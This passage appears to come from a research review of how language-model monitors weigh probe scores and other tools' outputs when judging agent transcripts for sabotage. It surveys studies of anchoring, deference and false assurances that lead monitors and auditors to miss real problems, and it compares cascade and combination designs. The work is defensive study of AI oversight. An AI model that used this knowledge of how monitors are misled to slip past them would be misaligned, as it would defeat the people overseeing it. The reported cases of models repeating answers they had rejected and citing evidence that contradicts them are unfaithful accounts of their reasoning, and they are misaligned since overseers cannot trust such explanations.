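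An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the network in 97.6% to 99.2% of cases. It could make up to six tool calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made only one, reading the predicted class and never requesting the anomaly score. Agreement rose with model size, from 60% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 97% for the 3-billion version and 98% for the 7-billion version. The smallest version, with 0.5 billion parameters, almost never managed to call the tool.

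The prompt told agents to gather evidence with tools before answering, which partly explains why they called the tool, but it did not tell them to adopt the result. Near-total agreement may also be specific to Qwen. With the same instructions in English, Qwen2.5-7B still agreed with the network 98% of the time, compared with only 53% for Mistral-7B and 60% for OLMo-2-7B.

The table gives the Qwen2.5-7B agents' accuracy, grouped by how many of a paper's neighbours in the citation network share its class.

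| Neighbours in the same class | Agent with text only | Network alone | Agent with network | Agent with neighbours' labels | Best of the three agents' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 16% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 41% |
| 30% to 70% | 20% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 42% | 71% | 71% | 81% | 93% |

In every group, the agent was much more accurate when it copied the network than when it relied on its own reading. Mistral and OLMo copied less and were less accurate as a result, scoring 32% and 36% on papers where the network alone reached 49%. A monitor would be sensible to follow a better-informed source in this way.

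Wang and Vemuri nevertheless call the agents parrots. They measure how much the agent loses by deferring by comparing it with an ideal selector, which picks a correct answer whenever any of the three agents found one. The selector does 12 to 22 percentage points better. This gap overstates what the agent could have achieved, because the selector knows the correct answers. The agent with the network also could not look up the neighbours' labels, which only agents in a separate condition could do.

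A fairer test is whether anyone could have predicted the network's errors. The researchers tried a simple rule that took its answer from the neighbours' labels when those mostly agreed, and from the network otherwise. It raised accuracy from 71% to 83% in the last group but lowered it from 29% to 18% in the first, and overall accuracy fell slightly, from 48.1% to 47.5%. Their best method, which used four cues including the network's confidence, reached 53.7%, compared with 65.6% for the ideal selector. Most of the accuracy seemingly lost through deference therefore could not have been recovered with those cues. They did not include the anomaly score, so it is unclear whether agents would have done better by reading it.

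As with a monitor given a probe score, the language model in this set-up reads a text and receives a trained classifier's output. The main difference is how well the language model does alone. The strongest text monitor on SHADE-Arena had an AUROC only one percentage point below the best probe's, so a monitor that copied the probe would discard its own reading, which is nearly as good. The neglect of the anomaly score also suggests putting information about a probe's reliability directly in the monitor's prompt, so that the monitor doesn't have to ask for it.

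### Judges that see an earlier score

Developers often use a language model as a judge to mark another model's answers, a task closer to monitoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a previous mark affects the next one. Eight judges marked 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers.

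Each judge marked every text under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the marking criteria. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The researchers repeated every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures, settings that control how random a model's output is, for a total of 192,000 calls. The table compares the third condition with the first.

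| Judge | Change in average mark | Change in share of answers passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The average mark fell by a statistically significant amount for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B. The fall was smallest for code reviews, at 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. That is mildly encouraging for monitors of coding agents, but there were only five code-review tasks.

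The random scores contained no information, so any movement towards them made the marks worse. But the judges couldn't know this, because the prompt presented each score as a real earlier evaluation. A careful reader who learned that a previous judge had given 2 out of 5 might reasonably lower their own mark a little. The old mark is weak evidence, though, because the judges were also told that the answer had been revised, so it presumably applied to an earlier version. A probe score deserves more weight because it applies to the transcript under review. All the prior scores were also below the pass mark, so they resembled an alarm, not an all-clear.

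### Does the number matter, or only its presence?

A judge that uses a score sensibly should respond more strongly to a 1 than to a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on a piece of creative writing for which a prior score had a large effect. Without a prior score, the model gave a 93% probability to 5 as the first digit of its mark and 7% to 4. With a prior score, the probability of a 4 rose to practically 100%, almost regardless of whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

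A monitor that reacted to a probe in this way would become more suspicious whenever it saw a score, however low. But the evidence for such a threshold is limited. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger Llama models hardly changed their marks on the texts chosen for them. GPT-4.1 behaved differently on another text, a summary. Its average mark there fell from 4.25 to 3.82 when it saw a prior score, and each additional point in the prior score raised its mark by 0.27. Ordinary partial adjustment would produce nearly the same figures if the judge always moved about a quarter of the way towards the prior score, a weight similar to the one Yaniv's students gave to advice.

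The researchers used the same summary to test two remedies. When they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion step by step before marking, the fall in its mark grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. When they told it to disregard prior scores and revision history, the fall was 0.46 points. This second instruction stopped the mark from varying with the prior score's value, but the presence of the extra information still lowered the mark. A developer who checked only whether the mark varied with the prior score would have thought the instruction had worked.

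### Wrong labels on real messages

Prior judgements also affected decisions on data from a company's messaging service. A classifier had labelled 441 messages as compliant, drifting from the approved campaign, or prohibited. Judged against human reviewers' labels, it got 219 right and 222 wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to judge the same messages.

On the 222 messages the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time without seeing the classifier's label and 11.3% of the time when it saw it. Seeing the wrong label thus reduced the number of correct answers by 48%. On the other 219 messages, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.18%).

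With the warning, GPT-4.1 was correct on 74.4% of the second group whether or not it saw a wrong label. It switched to the wrong label on 7 of 163 messages with the warning and on 20 of 149 with step-by-step analysis. At least for this model and this kind of message, the warning therefore worked when the task was to choose a category, although it had failed when the task was to give a numerical mark.

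These figures show that the wrong labels did harm, but not whether GPT-4.1 trusted the classifier too much. Across both groups, GPT-4.1 judged 215 of the 441 messages (49%) correctly on its own. The classifier's overall accuracy was also just under 50%. A judge should give substantial weight to a source as accurate as itself, provided their errors differ. GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels in the experiment, so trusting them could only do harm. On ordinary messages, about half the labels would have been right, and following them might have corrected some of GPT-4.1's own errors. A test that shows a monitor only a probe's false alarms would have the same flaw.

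### Agents that pass on false results

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two explanations because they checked what each agent could do without its tool. They tested 14 models with three tools. Agents answered factual questions with a web search, summarised papers and novels with help from a second language model, and did arithmetic by running code. The researchers altered the part of each tool's output that mattered for the answer. For example, search results might name a former German chancellor as the current one. The code tool's result was too large or too small by a factor of up to two, and in half of the problems it also had the wrong sign.

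The adoption rate is the share of runs in which an agent that received the false content repeated it in its final answer. The override rate is the same share, counting only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models for plausible errors.

| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
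|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models differed widely in how often they adopted false results. With the code tool, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of them and Gemini 3.7 Flash 8.3%, but GPT-5.4 nano adopted 60.4%. Larger models generally adopted fewer, though not with every tool, so the rise in deference with size among the small Qwen2.5 models does not hold for models in general. On a set of 90 search questions, even strong models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) adopted false answers in 49% to 59% of cases and had override rates of 33% to 40%.

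An override is a mistake in hindsight, but an agent doesn't know in advance which of its memories are right. The researchers also tested six of the models with unaltered tools, and accuracy was 94% with correct search results, compared with 53% from memory. Even if every false result led to a wrong answer, an agent that always followed the search would do better than its own memory as long as fewer than about 44% of searches returned false results. Always following the search is therefore reasonable with most search tools. In arithmetic, the same six models scored nearly 100% with a correct tool and 86% without one, so always trusting the tool improves accuracy only if it is wrong less than about 14% of the time.

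Over-reliance is easier to establish when an agent could have recognised the error. One altered search result, for example, gave the German chancellor as "11". Agents repeated unrelated answers like this in 12.6% of cases, far less often than plausible ones, so they screened results, but not well enough. They also adopted 56% of false numerical results with the right sign, compared with 15% of those with the wrong sign. A monitor might likewise question a probe score that contradicts everything in the transcript but accept one that is only moderately too high.

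### Doubts that do not reach the answer

Agents sometimes noted that a result looked wrong and then repeated it anyway. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning before the final answer in runs where agents adopted a false result. With the code tool, Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs and the correct value in 73%. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 96% and 64%. Some of the conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting, and a model can mention a value without endorsing it. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of answers that contained false search or code results included a warning.

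The researchers also trained linear probes on three models' activations from just after the tool returned its first result. The probes distinguished correct results from false ones with AUROCs of at least 0.993. The activations therefore contained information about the error, although a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to choose its answer.

A monitor's written analysis doesn't reliably show how much weight the monitor gives a probe's score. The monitor could write that the score is doubtful and still produce a suspicion rating that follows it closely. To measure that weight, a developer would have to compare the monitor's final ratings with and without the score.

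In arithmetic, six models adopted 40.2% of false numbers when their own code tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user's message stated the same numbers. The prompt had instructed them to use the code tool, so they may have thought reporting its result was part of the task. With search results, the adoption rate was high in both cases, at 75.4% and 77.4%.

A probe score would normally appear in the monitor's prompt, as the user's numbers did. But the models could do most of the arithmetic themselves, whereas a monitor can't recalculate a probe score. In that respect, the score is more like a search result about a fact the model can't verify. Prompts, reliability labels and further training reduced adoption in some of the researchers' tests, but none came close to eliminating it.

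### Human experts and algorithms

A source's label might affect how much a model trusts it, as labels do with people. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested this on a larger and a smaller model from each of three families (GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4). The models first rated, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. The average ratings were close, and only GPT-5 had a statistically significant gap, in favour of algorithms. But all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than chance would predict.

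The researchers then had the models bet $100 on either an expert or an algorithm to get the next case right in tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. Before betting, a model saw ten past predictions from each, along with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor half the time and the algorithm the other half, so a model that looked only at the record would do equally well in both situations.

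The current models came close to this. The table converts the researchers' regression results into the probability of betting on the better predictor in a typical task. It also includes eight older models from 2024.

| Model size | Better predictor | 2024 models | January 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Human expert | 31% | 93% |
| Smaller | Algorithm | 78% | 98% |
| Larger | Human expert | 68% | 96% |
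| Larger | Algorithm | 97% | 99.6% |

The remaining preference for algorithms has borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). In 2024 it was strong and contradicted the models' ratings when asked directly, which were 5 to 31 points higher on average for human experts. The preference changed within about a year and a half, so findings about older models may no longer hold.

Of the four experiments, these bets least resemble a monitor's situation. The models had no case to read and no judgement of their own to defend, and the difference between 90% and 50% was easy to see. A probe and a monitor may be much closer in accuracy, so a label could have more influence. But the method is good for detecting unjustified trust, because it changes the source's name but not its track record. A developer could show a monitor the same score with the same error rates, attributed once to a probe and once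 to a human reviewer. Any consistent difference in the monitor's ratings would be due to the label.

### Comparing the change with the right change

The most direct way to measure deference is to calculate how much the model's confidence should have changed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. In a second prompt, they told it which answer another language model had given and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100%. This adviser was fictitious, so they could vary both freely. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate the correct new confidence for each question.

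When the second prompt did not show Gemma its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as much as it should have after opposing advice. For example, if Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds in favour of its answer should fall from 4:1 to 1.7:1. That leaves it 63% confident, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it 37% confident, and it would switch. Gemma switched more often when the adviser was more accurate, so it used the accuracy figure. But when its own confidence was below about 77%, it also switched more than half the time after an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, disagreed.

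Gemma switched its answer after opposing advice 85% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 39% of the time when it could, because seeing that answer made it more confident. The same monitor could therefore seem deferential or stubborn depending on whether its prompt includes its earlier verdict. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies.

Supporting advice raised Gemma's confidence by 1.095 times the amount calculated as correct. That calculation treated the adviser's errors as independent of Gemma's, although the prompt described both models as trained on the same data. If their errors overlapped, the advice should have raised Gemma's confidence by less than the calculated amount, and Gemma gave it too much weight. A test of how a monitor uses a probe score would have the same flaw if it calculated the correct response from the probe's overall error rates, without checking how often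 the probe and the monitor err on the same transcripts.

Newer models can do much better when they have all the relevant figures. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and decides three times whether to rely on it, check it or help it. The prompt stated how the partner behaved and what each action cost, which was enough to calculate the best choice at every step. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of the scenarios, while the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

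They also wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner or in how that evidence had come about. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its choice in every pair, but it made the best choice in both histories in only 86% of them. In one pair, the best choice was a basic contract after a partner's success and a contract that rewarded performance after a failure. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and an expensive guarantee after the failure. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether it responded to the evidence. A monitor could also pass such a test by raising its suspicion after every high probe score, even if it raised it too far each time.

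## Do language models check a tool's claim before relying on it?

A model that can check a tool's output doesn't have to trust it. For example, a model told that line 12 of a program tests an index before using it can read line 12. Two studies from autumn 2026 examine whether models make such checks unprompted, and whether an answer that fails a check still ends up in their final output. Both are indirect evidence about monitors, since one gave models notes about program code and the other gave them proposed answers to problems.

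### True and false notes about the same code

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had language models audit functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of security fixes to C and C++ programs. For each fix, PrimeVul contains the vulnerable function and the same function after the patch. An auditor that understands the code should flag the vulnerable version and clear the patched one. The main set had 187 pairs from 60 projects, including the Linux kernel.

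Liu and Gao wrote an analyser that lists a function's risky operations, such as reading from an array or dividing. For each operation, it notes which conditions always hold at that point and what the function fails to guarantee. They then showed models the same functions under six conditions:

- no notes
- all the true notes
- only the true notes about operations near the patch
- only true notes about other operations
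- a false assurance that the missing check exists (vulnerable functions only)
- a false alarm that the check added by the patch is missing (patched functions only)

A model could refute every false note by reading the function. According to one false assurance, line 12 made sure an index was not negative, but that line only returned −1.

The main comparison is between false and true notes about the same operations in the same function. Comparing false notes with no notes would have been harder to interpret, because any note, true or false, also draws attention to a particular operation.

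Showing all of the true notes raised accuracy by 2 percentage points in the two models tested, and showing only the relevant ones raised it by 4 to 6 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. The table shows the results when false notes replaced the relevant true ones in the first four model configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found, true notes | Vulnerable functions found, false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes | Patched functions cleared, false alarms |
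|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, deepseek-chat missed ten vulnerable functions that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with them. Each false assurance replaced a true warning, so losing the warnings could explain some of this drop. But relevant true notes had raised the model's detection rate by only about 6 points, so their loss probably doesn't explain the whole 11-point fall. The fall for deepseek-v4-pro is based on 29 functions and isn't statistically significant.

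Both deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash cleared significantly more patched functions when a note wrongly listed a check as missing than when a note correctly listed the check as present.

Liu and Gao then tested seven more models from four vendors. False assurances significantly lowered detection in four of them, by 19 points each for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-Max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

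### Measuring movement towards the note

Accuracy can hide how much a model relies on the notes. A model that flags nearly every function has little room to become more suspicious after a false alarm, and it may go on flagging vulnerable functions whatever the assurances say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in the direction of the note:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), on vulnerable functions

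alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), on patched functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Suppose a model calls 20% of vulnerable functions safe when given true notes and 30% when given false assurances. Its assurance shift is +0.10. If it also calls 40% of patched functions vulnerable when given true notes and 35% when given false alarms, its alarm shift is −0.05. The negative value means that the model made this error less often with false alarms than with true notes. The asymmetry is the assurance shift minus the alarm shift, or +0.15. It would be zero if the model followed false assurances and false alarms equally.

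Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, where the mean asymmetry was +0.13. They therefore wrote down their hypothesis and analysis before running the seven new models, although they published that record only afterwards. The mean asymmetry in the new models was +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24), and it was positive in six of the seven. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe" by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06.

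The measure does not fully remove the effect of a model's general leaning. Kimi K2.6 called 79% of functions vulnerable with true notes, and neither kind of false note had any effect. That could mean the model judged the notes well, or that it would have flagged almost any function.

### An alarm starts a search and an assurance ends it

The models' written answers suggest that the two kinds of note had different effects because an alarm prompted the model to look for the check, while an assurance gave it a reason not to. After an alarm, a model typically went to the operation, found the check and dismissed the note as a false positive. After an assurance, it more often repeated the note as fact and moved on to other operations.

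The models also disputed false alarms more often than false assurances. By a conservative count based on wording, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms and 28% of false assurances, and Kimi K3 disputed 61% and 24%. The gap was smaller but still clear in a sample of answers labelled by two language models. Based on those labels, the estimated rejection rate was 70% to 81% for false alarms and 43% to 50% for false assurances.

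Another possible explanation is that assurances are harder to refute, because a model has to establish that a check is missing, whereas it can refute an alarm by finding one. Liu and Gao tested this by giving deepseek-chat the notes in a separate request and asking it to compare each claim with the code. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, and wrongly refuted only 2% of the true assurances. The model could therefore usually recognise a false assurance, but often failed to during an audit.

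Two details complicate this conclusion. First, false assurances may have been harder to refute than false alarms, which may explain part of the gap. Most functions had several false notes, and one that survives the check may be enough to mislead an auditor. In the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 patched ones. Second, the model also rejected 45% of the *true* concerns, so its success with false alarms may partly reflect a general scepticism about alarms. That scepticism would be dangerous in a monitor, because the monitor would dismiss real alarms.

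At first, qwen-plus did not fit the pattern. It disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms (45% against 36%), and when it disputed an assurance, its verdict was correct in 35 of 37 cases. But on a new sample of functions, false assurances lowered its detection rate from 89% to 78%. On that sample, the rate for deepseek-chat fell by only 6 points, which was not significant. When Liu and Gao pooled the samples, both models' detection rates fell by about 8 points. One sample of 83 functions is evidently too small to show that a particular model is immune.

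The results are consistent with models stopping their search once they read an assurance, but they don't prove it. The prompts described the model as a security auditor, which may have made alarms seem more important than assurances. Models trained to be agreeable may also readily accept a statement that leaves them less work to do. Liu and Gao tried eight ways of presenting the notes, and instructions in the audit prompt did not reliably solve the problem.

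### How a proposed answer changes a model's own

Liu and Gao compared final verdicts, so their results don't show how strongly a model favoured its own view before it saw the notes. Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured this directly in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, running more than ten million trials on arithmetic, logic and science problems with twelve open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Before showing a model a proposed answer, they recorded the probability it gave to that answer and to the correct one. They then showed it the proposed answer, attributed to a user or a tool, and measured both probabilities again.

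They found that the change approximately follows a simple law:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + push

Here the odds compare the proposed answer with the correct one. The weight w is how much of its earlier preference the model keeps, and the push is the boost the proposed answer gets from being proposed. In the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, w is 1. The strength of a tool's answer as evidence depends on how often the tool is right and which errors it tends to make, not on what the model believed beforehand.

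One of their problems is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, but the calculator reports 137. Suppose a model initially finds 127 twenty times as likely as 137, so the log-odds of 137 are −3.0, and the calculator's report adds 2.0. If the model gives its initial preference full weight (w = 1), the log-odds become −3.0 + 2.0 = −1.0. If these are the only two candidates, 137 has a probability of 27% and the model keeps the right answer. With w = 0.4, the model discards 60% of its initial preference, so the log-odds become −1.2 + 2.0 = 0.8. The probability of 137 is then 69%, and the model switches to the wrong answer.

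In the nine models tested on arithmetic, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. In every model, it was lower when the proposed answer came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma-4-E4B kept none of its earlier preference after a tool result. By contrast, the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave nearly full weight to their own reading and too little to the classifier's output.

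A weight below 1 isn't always a mistake, because the benchmark uses the model's first probabilities without correcting them. If those probabilities are overconfident, shrinking them improves accuracy, just as Platt scaling can correct a detector's score. The first probabilities were often poor. Depending on the model, the most likely wrong answer initially had a higher probability than the correct one on 77% to 96% of the problems suitable for this comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the models departed from Bayes' rule applied to their own probabilities, but not that every departure made their answers worse.

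In the arithmetic tests, the push ranged from 7 to 36, so even the smallest multiplied the odds by about 1,100. A push that large can be reasonable when the tool's output is a number. If a calculator is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong answers, its output justifies a push of 9.1, because a wrong calculation would rarely produce exactly that number. If there are only two possible answers, the same calculator justifies a push of only 2.2. A probe's flag resembles the two-answer case, and the earlier example probe justified a push of 3.7. A monitor that treated a flag like a calculator result would give it far too much weight.

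Kawada and Kellis also tested the effect of repeating evidence. Models largely discounted an exact repeat of a message, correctly, since it added no information. A second message that presented the same answer differently had more influence. A monitor might similarly ignore an exact repeat of a flag but count the same evidence twice if one part of the prompt described the transcript as "selected for review" and another gave the probe score behind that selection.

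### Errors the model was already prone to

The answers a model tends to give unaided also determine which wrong answers persuade it. For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 unaided answers from a model and used half of them to identify its most common wrong answer. They then showed the model either that answer or a wrong answer it had never given, which was about as far from the correct one.

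All nine models adopted their own typical errors more often than other wrong answers. Gemma-4-31B accepted 65% of its typical errors and 6% of the other wrong answers, while the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted 99% and about 65%. Bayes' rule also predicts that a model will more readily accept a wrong answer it already finds plausible. But most models accepted their typical errors more readily than this initial support would explain.

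The models gave more weight to a tool's claim when it matched their own typical errors, whereas a careful reader would discount agreement from a tool that tends to make the same mistakes. This makes overlapping errors more harmful. A monitor that mistakes a routine firewall change for sabotage could be especially easy to persuade if the probe reacts to the same command. A test that uses random scores would underestimate this problem, because random scores agree with the monitor's errors only by chance.

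Wrong evidence also does more harm to a model that would have done well without it, so a misleading detector score would do more harm to a monitor that reads transcripts well on its own. A wrong answer close to the truth cut the models' success rate from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved alone. It raised the rate from 0.4% to 16% on problems they almost never solved alone, perhaps because it gave them a rough idea of where to look.

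### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis studied how models handle answers they could recognise as wrong. They gave the models logic puzzles in which a solution must meet every condition on a list. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, but finding a solution takes much more work. In one test, a model judged whether a proposed solution was valid. In another, it was shown the same proposed solution and had to solve the puzzle.

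When they could write out their reasoning, eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When the models had to solve the puzzle themselves, they submitted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid solution, submitted all of them.

These figures exaggerate how far models ignore their own judgement. The two tests were separate conversations, so a model solving the puzzle had no record of having rejected the solution. It also had to give only the answer, without any working, and the researchers had switched off its reasoning mode. When the models had to judge a solution in one word, ten of the twelve were no better than chance at telling valid solutions from invalid ones, so many of them had probably not detected the error by the time they answered. They also had to provide some solution,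 and a weak model had little chance of finding a better one. Ministral-3B, for example, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles by itself.

Further tests on physics and molecular biology problems partly answer these objections. Models adopted 42% to 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, and more than 80% in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task that the researchers could measure. Some tests let the models write up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of the twelve models typically used no more than 33. Gemma-4-31B did use the space, and it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer immediately, 45% when its working was relatively short and 21% when it was long. As in the code audits, the models mostly had the ability to check but did not use it. However, Kawada and Kellis's models were small compared with the best current ones, and a monitor that reasons at length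 by default may behave more like Gemma.

Checking within the same task doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. The agents studied by Yang and colleagues made more tool calls after false results than after correct ones, especially when running code, but they sometimes questioned a false result and still repeated it.

A model can also consult the right check and misread it. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) describes a system in which language models identify the type of attack in network traffic. Some tools gave corrupted labels, which the models could compare with a trust score based on similar known cases. In 307 cases, a model adopted the corrupted label although the trust score favoured the correct one. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited the trust score as support for the wrong label. For example, one model wrote that the score supported "benign"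 when it pointed to a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server. A model's citing a score is therefore poor evidence that it understood the score. The figures cover only cases in which the model chose the wrong label, so they don't show how often models misread the score overall.

A model may base its explanation on its answer. Kawada and Kellis altered the activations of Llama-3.1-8B so that it stopped adopting the proposed answers in 60 arithmetic problems. It still labeled 58 of the proposed answers correct before answering, but labeled all 60 incorrect afterwards. If a monitor rates suspicion before explaining the rating, its explanation may likewise justify a rating that it reached for other reasons.

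### Verdicts without a claim to check

A probe score usually isn't specific enough to check, unlike Liu and Gao's notes. It is more like the bare verdicts that Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*. They told eight models that an automated analysis had marked a function "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE", without giving a reason. The 435 vulnerable functions and their 435 patched counterparts also came from PrimeVul, and each appeared with both labels.

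With the "vulnerable" label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points more of the vulnerable functions than with the "safe" label, but it also wrongly flagged 32 points more of the patched ones. For Llama 3.3, the increases were 41 and 45 points. GPT-5.2, by contrast, found 9 points fewer vulnerable functions and flagged 11 points fewer patched ones. Across all the cues that Shahriar and colleagues tested, including the author's reputation and the wording of the task, detections and false alarms rose and fell almost equally, so the cues changed how often the models flagged code without making them better at telling vulnerable code from patched code.

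Neither label consistently had the larger effect. Compared with a neutral prompt, the "safe" label lowered Qwen3 Coder's detection rate by 18 points, and the "vulnerable" label raised it by 9. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop was 12 points and the rise was 16. The "vulnerable" label generally didn't backfire as Liu and Gao's false alarms had, though GPT-5.2 was the main exception. The label probably didn't backfire for most models because it gave them no particular check to look for, so they couldn't dismiss the warning by finding one.

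The answer format may also explain the difference. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, whereas Liu and Gao asked for step-by-step reasoning, so their models could write more as they searched the code. The two studies also used different models.

Relying on the label may have been reasonable, because the models could barely distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones. Half of the functions were vulnerable, and only 49% to 55% of the models' flags were correct. A monitor that can judge a transcript reliably on its own has less reason to change its verdict because of a label.

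### A hypothesis about low probe scores

These results suggest that a low probe score could act as an assurance and lead a monitor to read the transcript less carefully. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these experiments used probe scores.

If a low score makes a monitor overlook evidence in the transcript, the harm would go beyond giving the score too much weight. In the earlier example, 1% of transcripts contain sabotage and the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. Suppose an unflagged transcript contains a type of payment that is 100 times as common in bad transcripts as in harmless ones, and that this evidence is independent of the probe. The probability of sabotage should then be about 17%, well above the 5% that justified a review in that example. A monitor that overlooks the payment because of the low score can't weigh the two pieces of evidence against each other.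 Low scores are also far more common than high ones in the example, where the probe leaves 97% of transcripts unflagged.

The main reason for doubt is that a monitor can't directly refute a bare score by reading the transcript. It can refute a false assurance that line 12 contains a check by reading line 12. But a score of 0.02 for the Cabo payment includes no claim that the payee is one of the user's friends or that the user approved the payment. If the monitor discovered that the payee was a stranger, that would make sabotage more likely but wouldn't prove the score wrong, because even a good probe gives some bad steps low scores. A low score also doesn't identify which part of the transcript the monitor can skip, so it may be less effective than a specific assurance at ending a search.

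The same difference makes it risky to assume that monitors will handle false alarms well. Models could dismiss Liu and Gao's false alarms because the check reported as missing was there in the code. A high probe score does not identify anything the monitor could look for to settle the question. The monitor may then become more suspicious of everything, as most models did after the bare "vulnerable" label, or it may accept the first innocent explanation it finds. A probe that marks individual steps or sentences would be closer to Liu and Gao's notes, since the monitor would at least know where to look.

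The hypothesis predicts what the monitor will notice as well as its final rating. A monitor that reads the whole Cabo transcript and gives a low score its proper weight should still mention the unfamiliar payee, then rate the payment as less suspicious. A monitor that stops searching because of the low score should mention the payee less often than when it sees no score.

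## Should the monitor see the score, or should the two be combined afterwards?

A low score can make a monitor stop reading early only if the monitor sees it. A developer can keep the score out of the prompt and still use the probe. In a *cascade*, the probe's score determines which transcripts the monitor reads. In *combination afterwards*, the monitor rates the transcript without seeing the score, and a formula fitted to labelled cases combines the score and the rating. In *combination by the monitor*, the prompt includes the score instead, and the monitor gives a single final rating.

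Researchers have tested cascades and formulas on thousands of conversations, but they have run few experiments in which the monitor combines the score with its own reading. Nobody seems to have compared all three arrangements on the same transcripts. The choice therefore rests partly on indirect evidence, including decades of research on whether experts or formulas combine evidence better.

### Letting the probe select

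A cascade saves computation, but the monitor can't catch a bad transcript it never receives. If the probe forwards 80% of the bad transcripts and the monitor catches 90% of those, the system catches 72%. A perfect monitor would only raise that to 80%.

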